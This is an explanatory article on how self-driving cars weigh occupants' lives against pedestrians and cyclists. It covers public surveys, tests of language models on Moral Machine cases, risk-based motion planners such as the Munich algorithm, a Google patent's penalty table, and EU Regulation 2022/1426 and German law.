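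| Viewpoint | Median occupant weight |
|---|---|
| Passenger | about 1 to 2 |
| Observer | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 to 1 |

The medians differ by viewpoint, but none is close to occupant priority. They are also lower than those implied by the 2015 American surveys, in which few people would sacrifice one passenger for one pedestrian. The gap could come from the difference in country or from how the researchers asked the question.

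People might also claim to be more selfless than they are. In their fifth experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. In the group that answered directly, 41.0% said the car should sacrifice the passengers to save the pedestrian.

The rest answered in a way that kept their opinion secret. They saw the same statement next to another one, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. No single answer reveals what a person thinks, but the total does. If a share π want the five sacrificed and a share p were born in those months, the expected share of "both or neither" answers is

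πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Based on German birth records, p is 0.158, so if 57% answer "both or neither", π is about 40%. The actual estimate was 40.1%, almost the same as in the direct group. The same technique had shown that far fewer people washed their hands properly during the pandemic than said so when asked directly, so it can reveal flattering answers. There was no sign of such answers here, but people may still be wrong about what they would want with a car coming at them.

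*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies, with more than ten thousand decisions, in which people who had less time to decide were more likely to sacrifice the passenger instead of the pedestrian. With more time, they moved towards saving the larger number of people.

Virtual reality makes the danger more vivid. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues in which people saw an imminent accident from inside the car or from the road. Those in the passenger's seat were less willing to have the car drive off a cliff, but both groups agreed that it should save the greater number. In one of the studies, the two viewpoints conflicted only in a scenario where the passenger was likely to suffer serious harm. Faulhaber and colleagues found that people became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number they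 could save rose from one to five, but not beyond that. Anyone who still refused to sacrifice themselves for five people would therefore probably refuse for fifty, and so holds something like occupant priority.

### Small risks instead of certain deaths

In real traffic, cars mostly distribute small risks among road users. In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, respondents could move an automated car sideways to any of 99 positions between two other vehicles. The chance of a collision was small in every position and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles involved.

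This design tests occupant priority quite directly. Suppose there is one person in the automated car, n people in the vehicle on the left and one in the vehicle on the right. If p(left) and p(right) are the chances of hitting each, the planner's cost is

p(left) × (w + n) + p(right) × (w + 1)

If the car gives very large weight to its occupant's safety, it should stay in the middle, where the occupant is safest, almost regardless of how many people are in the fuller vehicle. But respondents who imagined themselves inside the car moved it about 1.6 positions away from the fuller vehicle for each extra person in that vehicle. When the car was empty, respondents moved it about 2.2 positions per extra person, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

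If the weight w is 1, the formula gives the same answer as it would for an empty car choosing between a vehicle with n + 1 people and one with two. Krügel and Uhl compared the two cases and found no significant difference. This is consistent with impartiality, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out weights well above or below 1.

Respondents might not have realised that moving off-centre put them in more danger. To check, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked 51 to put the car where their own risk was lowest. On average, they chose the middle. The risk was still imaginary, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants losing money whenever their car crashes.

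When a car with one occupant was on one side and a cyclist on the other, respondents gave the cyclist slightly more room, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The cyclist's lack of protection can't explain it, because every collision was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that giving cyclists more room could be justified because they impose less danger on others, which is close to the German commission's rule about non-involved parties.

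Results are similar when people face a risk of injury instead of certain death. In four experiments by de Melo and colleagues, most people programmed their car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, although the choice depended on how much danger they perceived.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of the debate about autonomous vehicles, describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this was best overall. The Moral Machine found only a slight preference for staying on course, but its scenarios involved a car whose brakes had failed, so staying on course did not include braking. The public may therefore be more sympathetic to a rule that keeps the car in its lane than the Moral Machine suggests.

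### The same cases put to language models

Researchers now test large language models on the Moral Machine's cases, partly because carmakers are exploring such models for driving. *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, an early replication, tested four. Ahmad and Takemoto extended it to 52, gave most of them 10,000 or 50,000 written cases each, and calculated the same average effects. The table shows results for passengers and pedestrians, where positive numbers indicate a preference for pedestrians. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

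| Respondent | Effect |
|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (latest version tested) | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 0.7 |

An effect of 0.7 means that the model spared the pedestrians about 85% of the time. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers about 85% of the time, and a later one favoured pedestrians about as often. Nothing suggests that Google intended this change. If a carmaker used such a model to make these choices, a routine update could reverse its cars' priorities without anyone deciding that it should.

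Later work suggests that larger language models answer more like people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that making a model ten times larger brings its answers about 21% closer to the human averages. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models. Size explains only about half of the variation between models.

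This measure is a poor guide to how a model weighs passengers against pedestrians. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's nine effects and the human ones. A model that matched people perfectly on the other eight attributes but had an effect of 0.7 for pedestrians would score 0.6, as close as any of the 52 models that Ahmad and Takemoto tested. The human averages also come from self-selected visitors who had to choose whom to spare, so a model that always treated people equally would get a worse score.

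The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the models' preferences as exaggerated, almost deterministic versions of human ones, and sensitive to the language of the prompt. They also depend on whom the model is told to imitate. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as, for example, a conservative, a woman or someone with a PhD. Some of the models' preferences changed direction between roles, although none of the nine preferences does so between such groups of people. Two of the three models tended to favour pedestrians more strongly whatever the role.

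A written answer about a crash does not show how a car would drive. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) comes closer to ordinary traffic by asking models whether a car should stop for pedestrians from different demographic groups. As the title indicates, the models can reproduce some of human drivers' biases. Most of the models tested were small, partly because large models are hard to run inside a car, and small models' moral answers differ most from people's.

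### Can a majority justify the rule?

Krügel and Uhl make the most ambitious case for using surveys to set rules. They start from contract theories of ethics, which hold that imposing a risk on people is acceptable only if they have agreed to it. People in a representative sample can give their views before anyone knows who will be in a particular emergency, and carmakers could train driving software on those answers. Drivers often fail to follow their principles under pressure, but software could apply them in every car.

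But a majority leaves out some of the people who bear the risk. Only 55% of the British respondents in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey wanted every car to save the most lives. The rest did not agree to that, and neither did anyone too young to take part. Under contract theory, there must be a reason for the people who lost the vote to accept the result, and the vote count alone is not such a reason.

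The majority may also be wrong. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, points out that the Moral Machine's visitors endorsed some unethical choices, such as saving dogs over criminals. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between black and white people. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. In a milder example, the Moral Machine team found that visitors' decisions favoured people of high status, yet most asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

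Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy and that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word, though critics sometimes suggest they claim more. They argue that people who reject the rules will refuse to use the cars or to tolerate them on the road, which would make the ethicists' work useless. They expect, for instance, a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a country that, like Germany, forbids cars to consider age. The risk of public rejection is a good reason to find out what people think and to explain an unpopular rule carefully, but not a reason to think the popular rule is right.

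Surveys could reasonably have more influence where several answers are defensible. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, says some of these choices are "judgement calls", neither right nor wrong. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in traffic simulations, describes a "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. For example, experts might first rule out occupant priority and any use of race or status, and a survey could then help choose a weight from the remaining range.

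Whoever designs that survey would still have to decide which viewpoint to ask people to take. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, people imagining themselves as passengers gave occupants more weight than people imagining themselves as pedestrians did, so a regulator could shift the result by rewording the question. Asking people to answer as observers avoids the most obvious bias, but *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* found that this does not necessarily make them neutral. Mayer and colleagues point to a more promising method, used by Huang and colleagues, in which people say what they would want if they did not know which of those affected they would be. People who had done this were more likely to favour saving the greater number in the next dilemma they saw.

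## How risk is shared in ordinary driving

Many engineers say that unavoidable crashes hardly ever happen, which would make surveys about them matter less. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, said that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall (2019) quotes him in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* and goes further, arguing that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in an emergency involving only one vehicle.

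### The case for always braking

Davnall's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a dilemma situation, the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. Otherwise braking would be enough.
2. To miss something that close, the car must steer sharply for its speed, and it may lose control.
3. If there are people or objects on every side, a car out of control is more dangerous than one slowing in a straight line.
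4. To know that a swerve was still worth the risk, the car would need more detail about its surroundings than its sensors can supply.
5. So it should brake in a straight line.

Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. Suppose a car is doing 80 km/h on a dry country road, with enough grip to brake or turn at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. It needs about 31 metres to stop, but only about 16 metres to move two metres sideways if it uses all its grip for steering. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car brakes, it still hits her at about 48 km/h, which on Monfort and Mueller's curve carries about an 8% risk of death. A swerve could miss her, but if she jumps the same way, the car hits her at nearly 80 km/h, and her risk of death is about 80%.

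Swerving is therefore safer for the pedestrian only if it works at least nine times in ten, and that doesn't count the danger to everybody else. This is a good reason to brake in most emergencies, but it doesn't show that braking is always best. Davnall accepts that a second moving vehicle complicates matters. Tolksdorf, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Bosch, are studying automatic emergency steering to protect pedestrians.

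Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* reaches a similar conclusion for practical reasons. A car can't predict with certainty what other people will do or how badly a crash will hurt them, so the article suggests weighting general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in lane.

### Small risks over millions of trips

A car that always brakes in an emergency still has to choose where to drive the rest of the time. Its position in its lane, its distance from a pedestrian and its gap to the vehicle in front all carry some risk. Goodall (2016) concedes in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that most drivers will never be in a fatal collision. But software repeats the same choices on every trip, so a slight imbalance in risk eventually affects who gets hurt.

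Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare programming a car's lane position with fitting a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it but makes an impact worse for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits a bull bar decides to kill anyone, and it is hard to prove that one caused a particular death. But a large enough fleet with bull bars will kill more pedestrians than the same fleet without them. A lane position programmed into every car can have the same kind of effect, which is why researchers call such cases statistical trolley problems.

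Goodall describes an example from a 2014 Google patent. A driverless car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and moves away from the truck, towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though none of them agreed to the change. Krügel and Uhl point out that the same patent also considers leaving more room for vulnerable road users, so the technique can favour either the car's occupants or people outside it.

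### How a planner scores a path

A motion planner that works with explicit costs usually goes through these steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, each with its own line and speed.
2. It compares each path with the predicted movements of other road users and estimates the probability of hitting each of them.
3. It estimates how severe each collision would be for each person involved.
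4. It multiplies probability by severity for each person and adds up the results, with harm to occupants multiplied by the occupant weight w.
5. It adds costs for discomfort, such as hard braking, and for slow progress.
6. It starts along the cheapest path, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

Suppose a car with one occupant is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car can pass 1, 1.5 or 2 metres from the cyclist, and each extra half-metre brings it closer to the lorry. Assume that one in ten collisions with the cyclist kills the cyclist, half of collisions with the lorry kill the car's occupant, and the lorry driver is never hurt. The table gives invented figures per billion passes.

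| Gap to cyclist | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist deaths | Occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 m | 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 2 m | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

If comfort and progress are the same for all three, the planner compares only the weighted deaths. The lowest value in each column is in bold.

| Gap to cyclist | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
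|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.05 | 2.25 | **3.00** |
| 1.5 m | 0.95 | **1.55** | 3.80 |
| 2 m | **0.75** | 2.15 | 7.40 |

Let w be the weight a car gives to an occupant's life relative to a cyclist's. When passing a cyclist, the car leaves 2 metres if w is below 2, 1 metre if w is above 12, and 1.5 metres in between. Over ten billion passes, impartial cars would kill 4 cyclists and between 3 and 4 occupants. Cars with a weight of 20 would kill 20 cyclists and perhaps one occupant, which is 16 more cyclists and about three fewer occupants. These deaths would occur without any car having faced a dilemma situation.

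The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. Suppose this cuts the total to 0.2 deaths per billion passes, which is 0.55 fewer than with the best of the three gaps. Goodall cites US government values from 2015 of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a person's time. At those prices, the extra safety is worth about half a cent per pass, which justifies a delay of only 1.4 seconds. If the lorry took longer than that to go by, an impartial planner using these values would overtake straight away.

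Setting w to 1 therefore still leaves the occupant with an advantage, because the occupant gets all the time saved by overtaking while the cyclist bears part of the risk. How heavily a company weighs delay can matter as much to cyclists as how it weighs lives.

### The Munich algorithm

A team at the Technical University of Munich has built the best-known planner that tries to share risk fairly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the method and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

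The planner uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go. It then estimates harm from the change in speed that each party would undergo. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × relative speed at impact

where m is mass. The harm is

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Harm is the estimated probability of a serious injury. The constants used to estimate it come from American crash records and depend on where the impact occurs, with separate sets for people inside and outside vehicles. The model leaves out age and sex. A person's risk R on a path is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along it.

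The cost of the path combines four terms:

J(risk) = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B, total harm, is the average risk across all road users in the scene.
- J_E, equality, is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- J_M, the worst-off, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. The planner can raise it to a power above 1, which shrinks the term to compensate for ignoring probability.
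- J_R, responsibility, adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1. Subtracting it makes the planner less protective of people who created the danger.

People can be responsible for a collision because they broke traffic rules or had more room to avoid it, as the rear driver does in a rear-end crash. Anyone in a motor vehicle also gets a small share of responsibility based on the vehicle's mass, however well it is driven. If a car occupant's share were 0.2 and a pedestrian's were zero, the occupant's weight in the total-harm part of the formula would be 0.8.

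The planner also has a cap on acceptable risk. It may exceed the cap only if every alternative is worse or impossible, and it then ignores comfort and progress. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, the car stays behind cyclists for as long as overtaking them would exceed the cap.

In the lorry example, the total-harm and equality terms both favour leaving the cyclist a 2-metre gap. The worst-off term is the same for all three gaps, because each carries some chance of hitting the lorry, so it would favour waiting instead.

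The equality term, however, can lead the planner to choose a path that makes the safest person less safe even if nobody else benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down, and here the safest person will often be the car's own occupant. In a scene with n people, adding a unit to the safest person's risk raises the average risk by 1/n but lowers the equality term by 2/n. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, so this change lowers the combined cost. To prevent levelling down, the weight on equality has to be less than half the weight on average risk.

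The responsibility term also needs a correction, because the published formula divides the total-harm term by the number of people but does not do the same for responsibility. With five people in the scene, the two terms together would reward the planner for endangering anyone whose share of responsibility was above one fifth, an outcome Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule out.

Kirchmair and Paulo responded to the algorithm in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the published criticism is that the algorithm takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Levelling down is one case in which the principles conflict.

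### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

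Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. The results for the 100 highest risks in each group were:

- For the car itself, the ethical and selfish planners produced similar risks.
- For all other road users together, the ethical planner produced much lower risks than the selfish one.
- For vulnerable road users, the improvement was especially large, though they still faced more risk than anyone else because collisions hurt them more.

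The crashes in the simulation broadly agreed with this, except that total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. The evidence that the ethical planner lowers estimated risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents injuries.

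Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner assesses all risk from the car's own point of view. A driver with a robotaxi in their blind spot, for example, is less able than the robotaxi to predict what will happen. They built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car is to others, and tested three versions of it. The egoistic version counts only the risk to the car, the altruistic one counts only the risk to others, and the collective one averages the two. These correspond roughly to an unlimited occupant weight, a weight of 0 and a weight of 1.

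Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the risk to the car itself by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car stopped and let another vehicle through. But when the collective car estimated that other drivers could predict its movements well, it merged into a narrower gap, so considering others did not always slow it down.

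Tolksdorf and colleagues set other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of it are still rudimentary. The other vehicles also did not react to the car, whereas a human driver would often brake if it pulled out. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the risk selfish driving causes, while leaving out the annoyance to other drivers.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a planner by trial and error on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, then tested it on 75 others. They limited the risk it could accumulate, measured using the Munich terms for total harm, equality and the worst-off. The table shows its average risk scores under the strictest limit, alongside those of a planner trained without those terms.

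| Planner | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Taking the risk to others into account made the car itself safer, presumably because a collision usually endangers both sides. But this benefit is not guaranteed. With the loosest limit, the selfish planner scored slightly better for its own car (0.025 against 0.031). Scores also varied widely between scenarios.

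One of the test scenes resembled the lorry example, with a cyclist ahead and dense traffic in the opposite lane. The planner without a risk cost tried to squeeze past, while the ethical planner stayed behind the cyclist, even though Li and Okhrin had given cyclists no extra weight in the risk cost.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging a vehicle's path by the reasons of the people it affects, not by risk alone. These people include policymakers and society as well as road users, and their reasons may concern legality or social norms as well as safety.

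### Numbers in company documents

Companies rarely publish figures for these trade-offs. The clearest published example is a patent granted to Google, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015). It describes a driverless car that has stopped behind a truck and can't see the traffic light properly. The car could move into the left-hand lane for a better view, but that carries some risk. The planner calculates a penalty for each possible bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability.

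| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Making a planned right turn harder | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties for moving, including 1.5 points for the sensor information the car would lose, total 8 if it is not planning to turn right. The better view is worth 30 points, so the car moves. If it is planning to turn right, the penalties total 58 and it stays where it is.

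Hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, but we can't infer from this how much weight occupants get relative to pedestrians. Each figure is for a whole event, so it combines the likely harm with the weight given to the person harmed, and a pedestrian is more likely to die in a collision than someone inside a car. If the pedestrian were five times as likely to die, the figures would be consistent with giving both people equal weight.

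The patent makes clear that the numbers are only illustrations. Using them in real cars would be alarming, because at these values a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as no worse than making a right turn harder. Waymo still thought the general method was worth protecting in August 2022, when it received a later patent with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). But a patent shows what a company wants to stop others from copying, and the company's cars may not use it.

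### Planners that learn from human drivers

A planner trained to imitate people may contain no such table. It learns from recordings of human drivers to do what they would probably have done, so it picks up their trade-offs. If they usually left a cyclist 1.5 metres in the lorry example, the planner would behave as if w were between 2 and 12. But the drivers may have overestimated the danger from the lorry rather than valued themselves that highly.

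Human drivers also treat cyclists differently for reasons nobody would deliberately program. The review *Interactions Between Heavy Trucks and Vulnerable Road Users* describes an instrumented-bicycle study in which large vehicles passed significantly closer than small ones, at an average of 1.15 metres. A planner trained on recordings of lorry drivers could learn to pass cyclists as closely.

In 2007 the researcher Ian Walker reported that drivers in two English cities passed closer to him when he wore a helmet while cycling, though a later reanalysis, *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, challenged his finding. If Walker was right, a planner that copied those drivers would give helmeted cyclists less room. Explicit harm minimisation can also put helmet wearers at greater risk. Goodall notes that a car designed to minimise harm, if forced to hit one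 of two motorcyclists, would always hit the one wearing a helmet.

A car that learns from human drivers will not necessarily put its occupants first. Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose collective planner makes a similar trade-off, cite evidence that human drivers accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of others. But ordinary driving contains very few crashes, so a planner can learn from recordings what gaps people normally leave, and little about how bad each kind of collision would be.

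Adding an explicit measure of risk during training helps only if the planner learns from it. Li and Okhrin found that their risk measure was close to zero most of the time, so they made the planner revisit rare dangerous moments more often. Without this, it exceeded its risk limit. Under the strictest limit, a simpler planner with no memory of earlier moments did worse for others when trained to be ethical (0.213) than when trained to be selfish (0.158). The scores varied too much to prove that ethical training backfired, but a company can't assume that a car will weigh risks the way its engineers specified in training.

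Goodall prefers explicit risk calculations partly for this reason. After a crash, investigators could follow the calculation, and a regulator could require a different weight. With a learned planner, they would have to infer the weight from how the car behaves.

### Heavy cars and empty vans

Heavier cars favoured their occupants over other road users long before cars had planning software. By the Munich formula, if two 1,200 kg cars meet head-on at 50 km/h each, both change speed by 50 km/h. If one weighs 2,400 kg instead, its speed changes by 33 km/h and the lighter car's by 67 km/h. Buying the heavier car therefore shifts risk onto the other driver, even though no one has programmed either car to favour its occupants.

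An impartial planner would offset some of the advantage that people in heavy cars have in a crash. Because they are likely to be hurt less in a collision with another car, the planner would accept a higher chance of such a collision to protect a cyclist. A planner that favours occupants would add to their advantage. But impartial software can also make matters worse for people in light cars. Goodall warns that a driverless car might keep a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy. It would then hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners are more likely to be poor.

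A delivery van with nobody inside is at the other extreme. In the lorry example, it would leave the cyclist 2 metres however much weight it gave to occupants, because it has none. It could also brake as hard as its tyres allow without hurting or upsetting a passenger, and there is less reason for it to hurry.

With a weight of 5, a robotaxi would leave the cyclist 2 metres when empty and 1.5 metres when carrying a passenger, and the cyclist would not know which to expect. Since Krügel and Uhl's respondents positioned empty and occupied cars much alike, one option is to program every car to drive as if it were empty. But Tolksdorf and colleagues' altruistic planner drove this way, and compared with their collective planner, it put the car at much greater risk without making other people consistently much safer.

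## What vehicle approval rules require

In the European Union, an approval authority must certify that each type of vehicle meets the technical rules before a company can sell it. This process is called type approval. For driverless vehicles, the central text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), one of the few laws anywhere that compares people inside the vehicle with people outside it.

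### The European rule and the vehicles it covers

Point 2.1.1 of Annex II deals with emergencies. The automated driving system must detect a risk of collision and brake or steer to avoid it, while minimising risks to its occupants and other road users. Three further points add limits:

- Under 2.1.1.1, if the car cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, it must not weight people by their personal characteristics.
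- Under 2.1.1.2, the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of life inside. This is the non-subordination rule.
- Under 2.1.2, the car's strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

The ban on using personal characteristics resembles the German commission's rule. The ban does not mention the number of people at risk, so software may still endanger one person rather than three. It also would not stop a car from favouring its occupants, because sitting in a particular car is not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense.

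The point about vulnerability is weaker than the points around it, which use "shall". It may also add very little, because any planner that estimates harm properly already accounts for a pedestrian being easier to kill than a driver. If the point is meant to go further, it means giving extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists, and therefore an occupant weight below 1.

All three points still hold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It changed definitions and assessment rules and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it did not change Annex II.

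The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or while parking. This includes a robotaxi confined to one city, but not a private car that can drive itself anywhere. Under the EU's small-series scheme, companies can also register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, so a fleet the size of Waymo's in America would take about three years to register as a single type.

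The 2026 amendment lifts that limit only for valet parking. The choice between occupants and pedestrians matters least there, because the car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself and often has nobody inside.

### Three readings of "subordinated"

The European Commission's research centre has published advice for manufacturers and approval authorities, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). It gives no guidance on any of the emergency requirements, including the non-subordination rule. That rule can be read in at least three ways.

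On a narrow reading, the rule bans only occupant priority. Subordinating one thing to another means ranking it lower, and a car that gives its occupant's life a weight of 20 does not strictly rank the lives of people outside lower, because it will still sacrifice its occupant if enough of them are at risk.

On the equality reading, the rule requires a weight of 1, meaning that a vehicle must give its occupants the same weight as other road users. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, from a Slovak law faculty, reads the rule this way, as upholding the equal value of all human life.

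On the ceiling reading, the weight on occupants' lives may be 1 or lower. The rule forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, but it does not forbid ranking them higher.

The barrier example from the first section shows how the three differ. Swerving gives the occupant a 2% risk of death. If the car brakes without swerving, the pedestrian's risk depends on the impact speed.

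| Reading | Weights allowed | Impact at 61 km/h (pedestrian's risk 30%) | Impact at 32 km/h (pedestrian's risk 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | any finite number | may swerve or brake straight | may swerve or brake straight |
| Equality | 1 | must swerve | must brake straight |
| Ceiling | 1 or below | must swerve | may swerve or brake straight |

Under the narrow reading, the rule would have almost no effect. A company could give its passenger's life a million times the weight of a pedestrian's, and its car would then let a pedestrian die for certain to spare the passenger a one-in-500,000 risk of death. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended a rule that a company could satisfy by giving passengers a very large weight instead of absolute priority.

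Choosing between the other two readings is harder. The wording favours the ceiling reading because it protects only one side, and the point about vulnerability also supports that reading. But point 2.1.1 also requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants. A car that swerves at 32 km/h accepts a 2% risk to its occupants to remove a 1% risk to someone outside, which is hard to describe as minimising occupant risk. A cautious manufacturer can avoid the dispute by using a weight of 1, which satisfies all three readings.

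### What the rule leaves out

The non-subordination rule, point 2.1.1.2, appears among the requirements for "critical" scenarios, which the regulation connects with unexpected conditions and emergencies. This position suggests that the rule is about emergencies, although a lawyer could reply that it contains no condition of its own, whereas the point before it applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable. Overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches is routine driving. For routine driving, the regulation requires the car to keep "appropriate distances" and to give the highest priority to human life, but it does not compare people inside the car with people outside it.

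Traffic law covers part of what the regulation leaves out, because the regulation requires cars to obey the rules of the country they drive in. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. In the lorry example from the previous section, a car with a weight of 20 would leave only 1 metre, which would be illegal in Germany.

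The rule also mentions only life, so it does not clearly cover injuries. This matters for driverless shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers. Where traffic rules set no limit, the regulation normally caps a shuttle's combined horizontal acceleration, including braking, at 2.4 m/s² to keep standing passengers from falling. From 30 km/h, a shuttle braking at this limit needs over 14 metres to stop, compared with 4 to 5 metres when braking hard on a dry road. The regulation recognises that exceeding the cap may be appropriate in an emergency, but it does not specify how to weigh passengers' falls against a non-fatal injury to a pedestrian.

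### Safer overall but more dangerous outside

A manufacturer also has to show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Under Article 2(28), risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. Because the definition combines everyone's risk, a lower risk for one group can offset a higher risk for another.

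Suppose driverless taxis replace human-driven ones in a city, with these invented death rates. For simplicity, nobody in other vehicles dies.

| Deaths per billion hours of driving | Human-driven taxis | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

Total deaths fall by a quarter, so the driverless taxis pass the test in Article 2(28), even though pedestrian deaths rise by more than a third. They also meet the regulation's only numerical benchmark, an indicative limit in a footnote of one death per ten million hours of operation, or 100 per billion. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and identifies the comparable services, provided it can justify both. It could set a separate target for pedestrians, but the definition does not require one.

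The non-subordination rule may not help. These taxis could give everyone equal weight in every emergency and still kill more pedestrians, for example by passing parked vans faster than human drivers do.

Regulators could close the gap with a second test requiring that risk not rise for any main group of road users. The German commission's argument for minimising casualties already assumed that everyone's risk would fall. Refusing approval to the taxis in the example would mean 25 more deaths per billion hours, which is a serious objection if the only alternative is human drivers. But a company that failed the second test could slow its cars near parked vans and apply again, and it has little reason to do so if only the total counts.

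### Germany's narrower version

Germany wrote its own rules before the EU did. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must put human life above other interests, and when it cannot avoid putting lives at risk, it must not favour anyone because of personal characteristics. The section sets no priority between occupants and people outside the car.

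In *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, Hessel (2021) told a parliamentary committee that the provision did not adequately address the ethical problem. He wanted a much clearer rule that followed the ethics commission more closely and reflected what the technology could do. Critics of the bill also noted that its definition of the safe state, in which a car stops when it can't continue, referred to other road users and third parties but left out passengers, and Parliament rewrote the definition.

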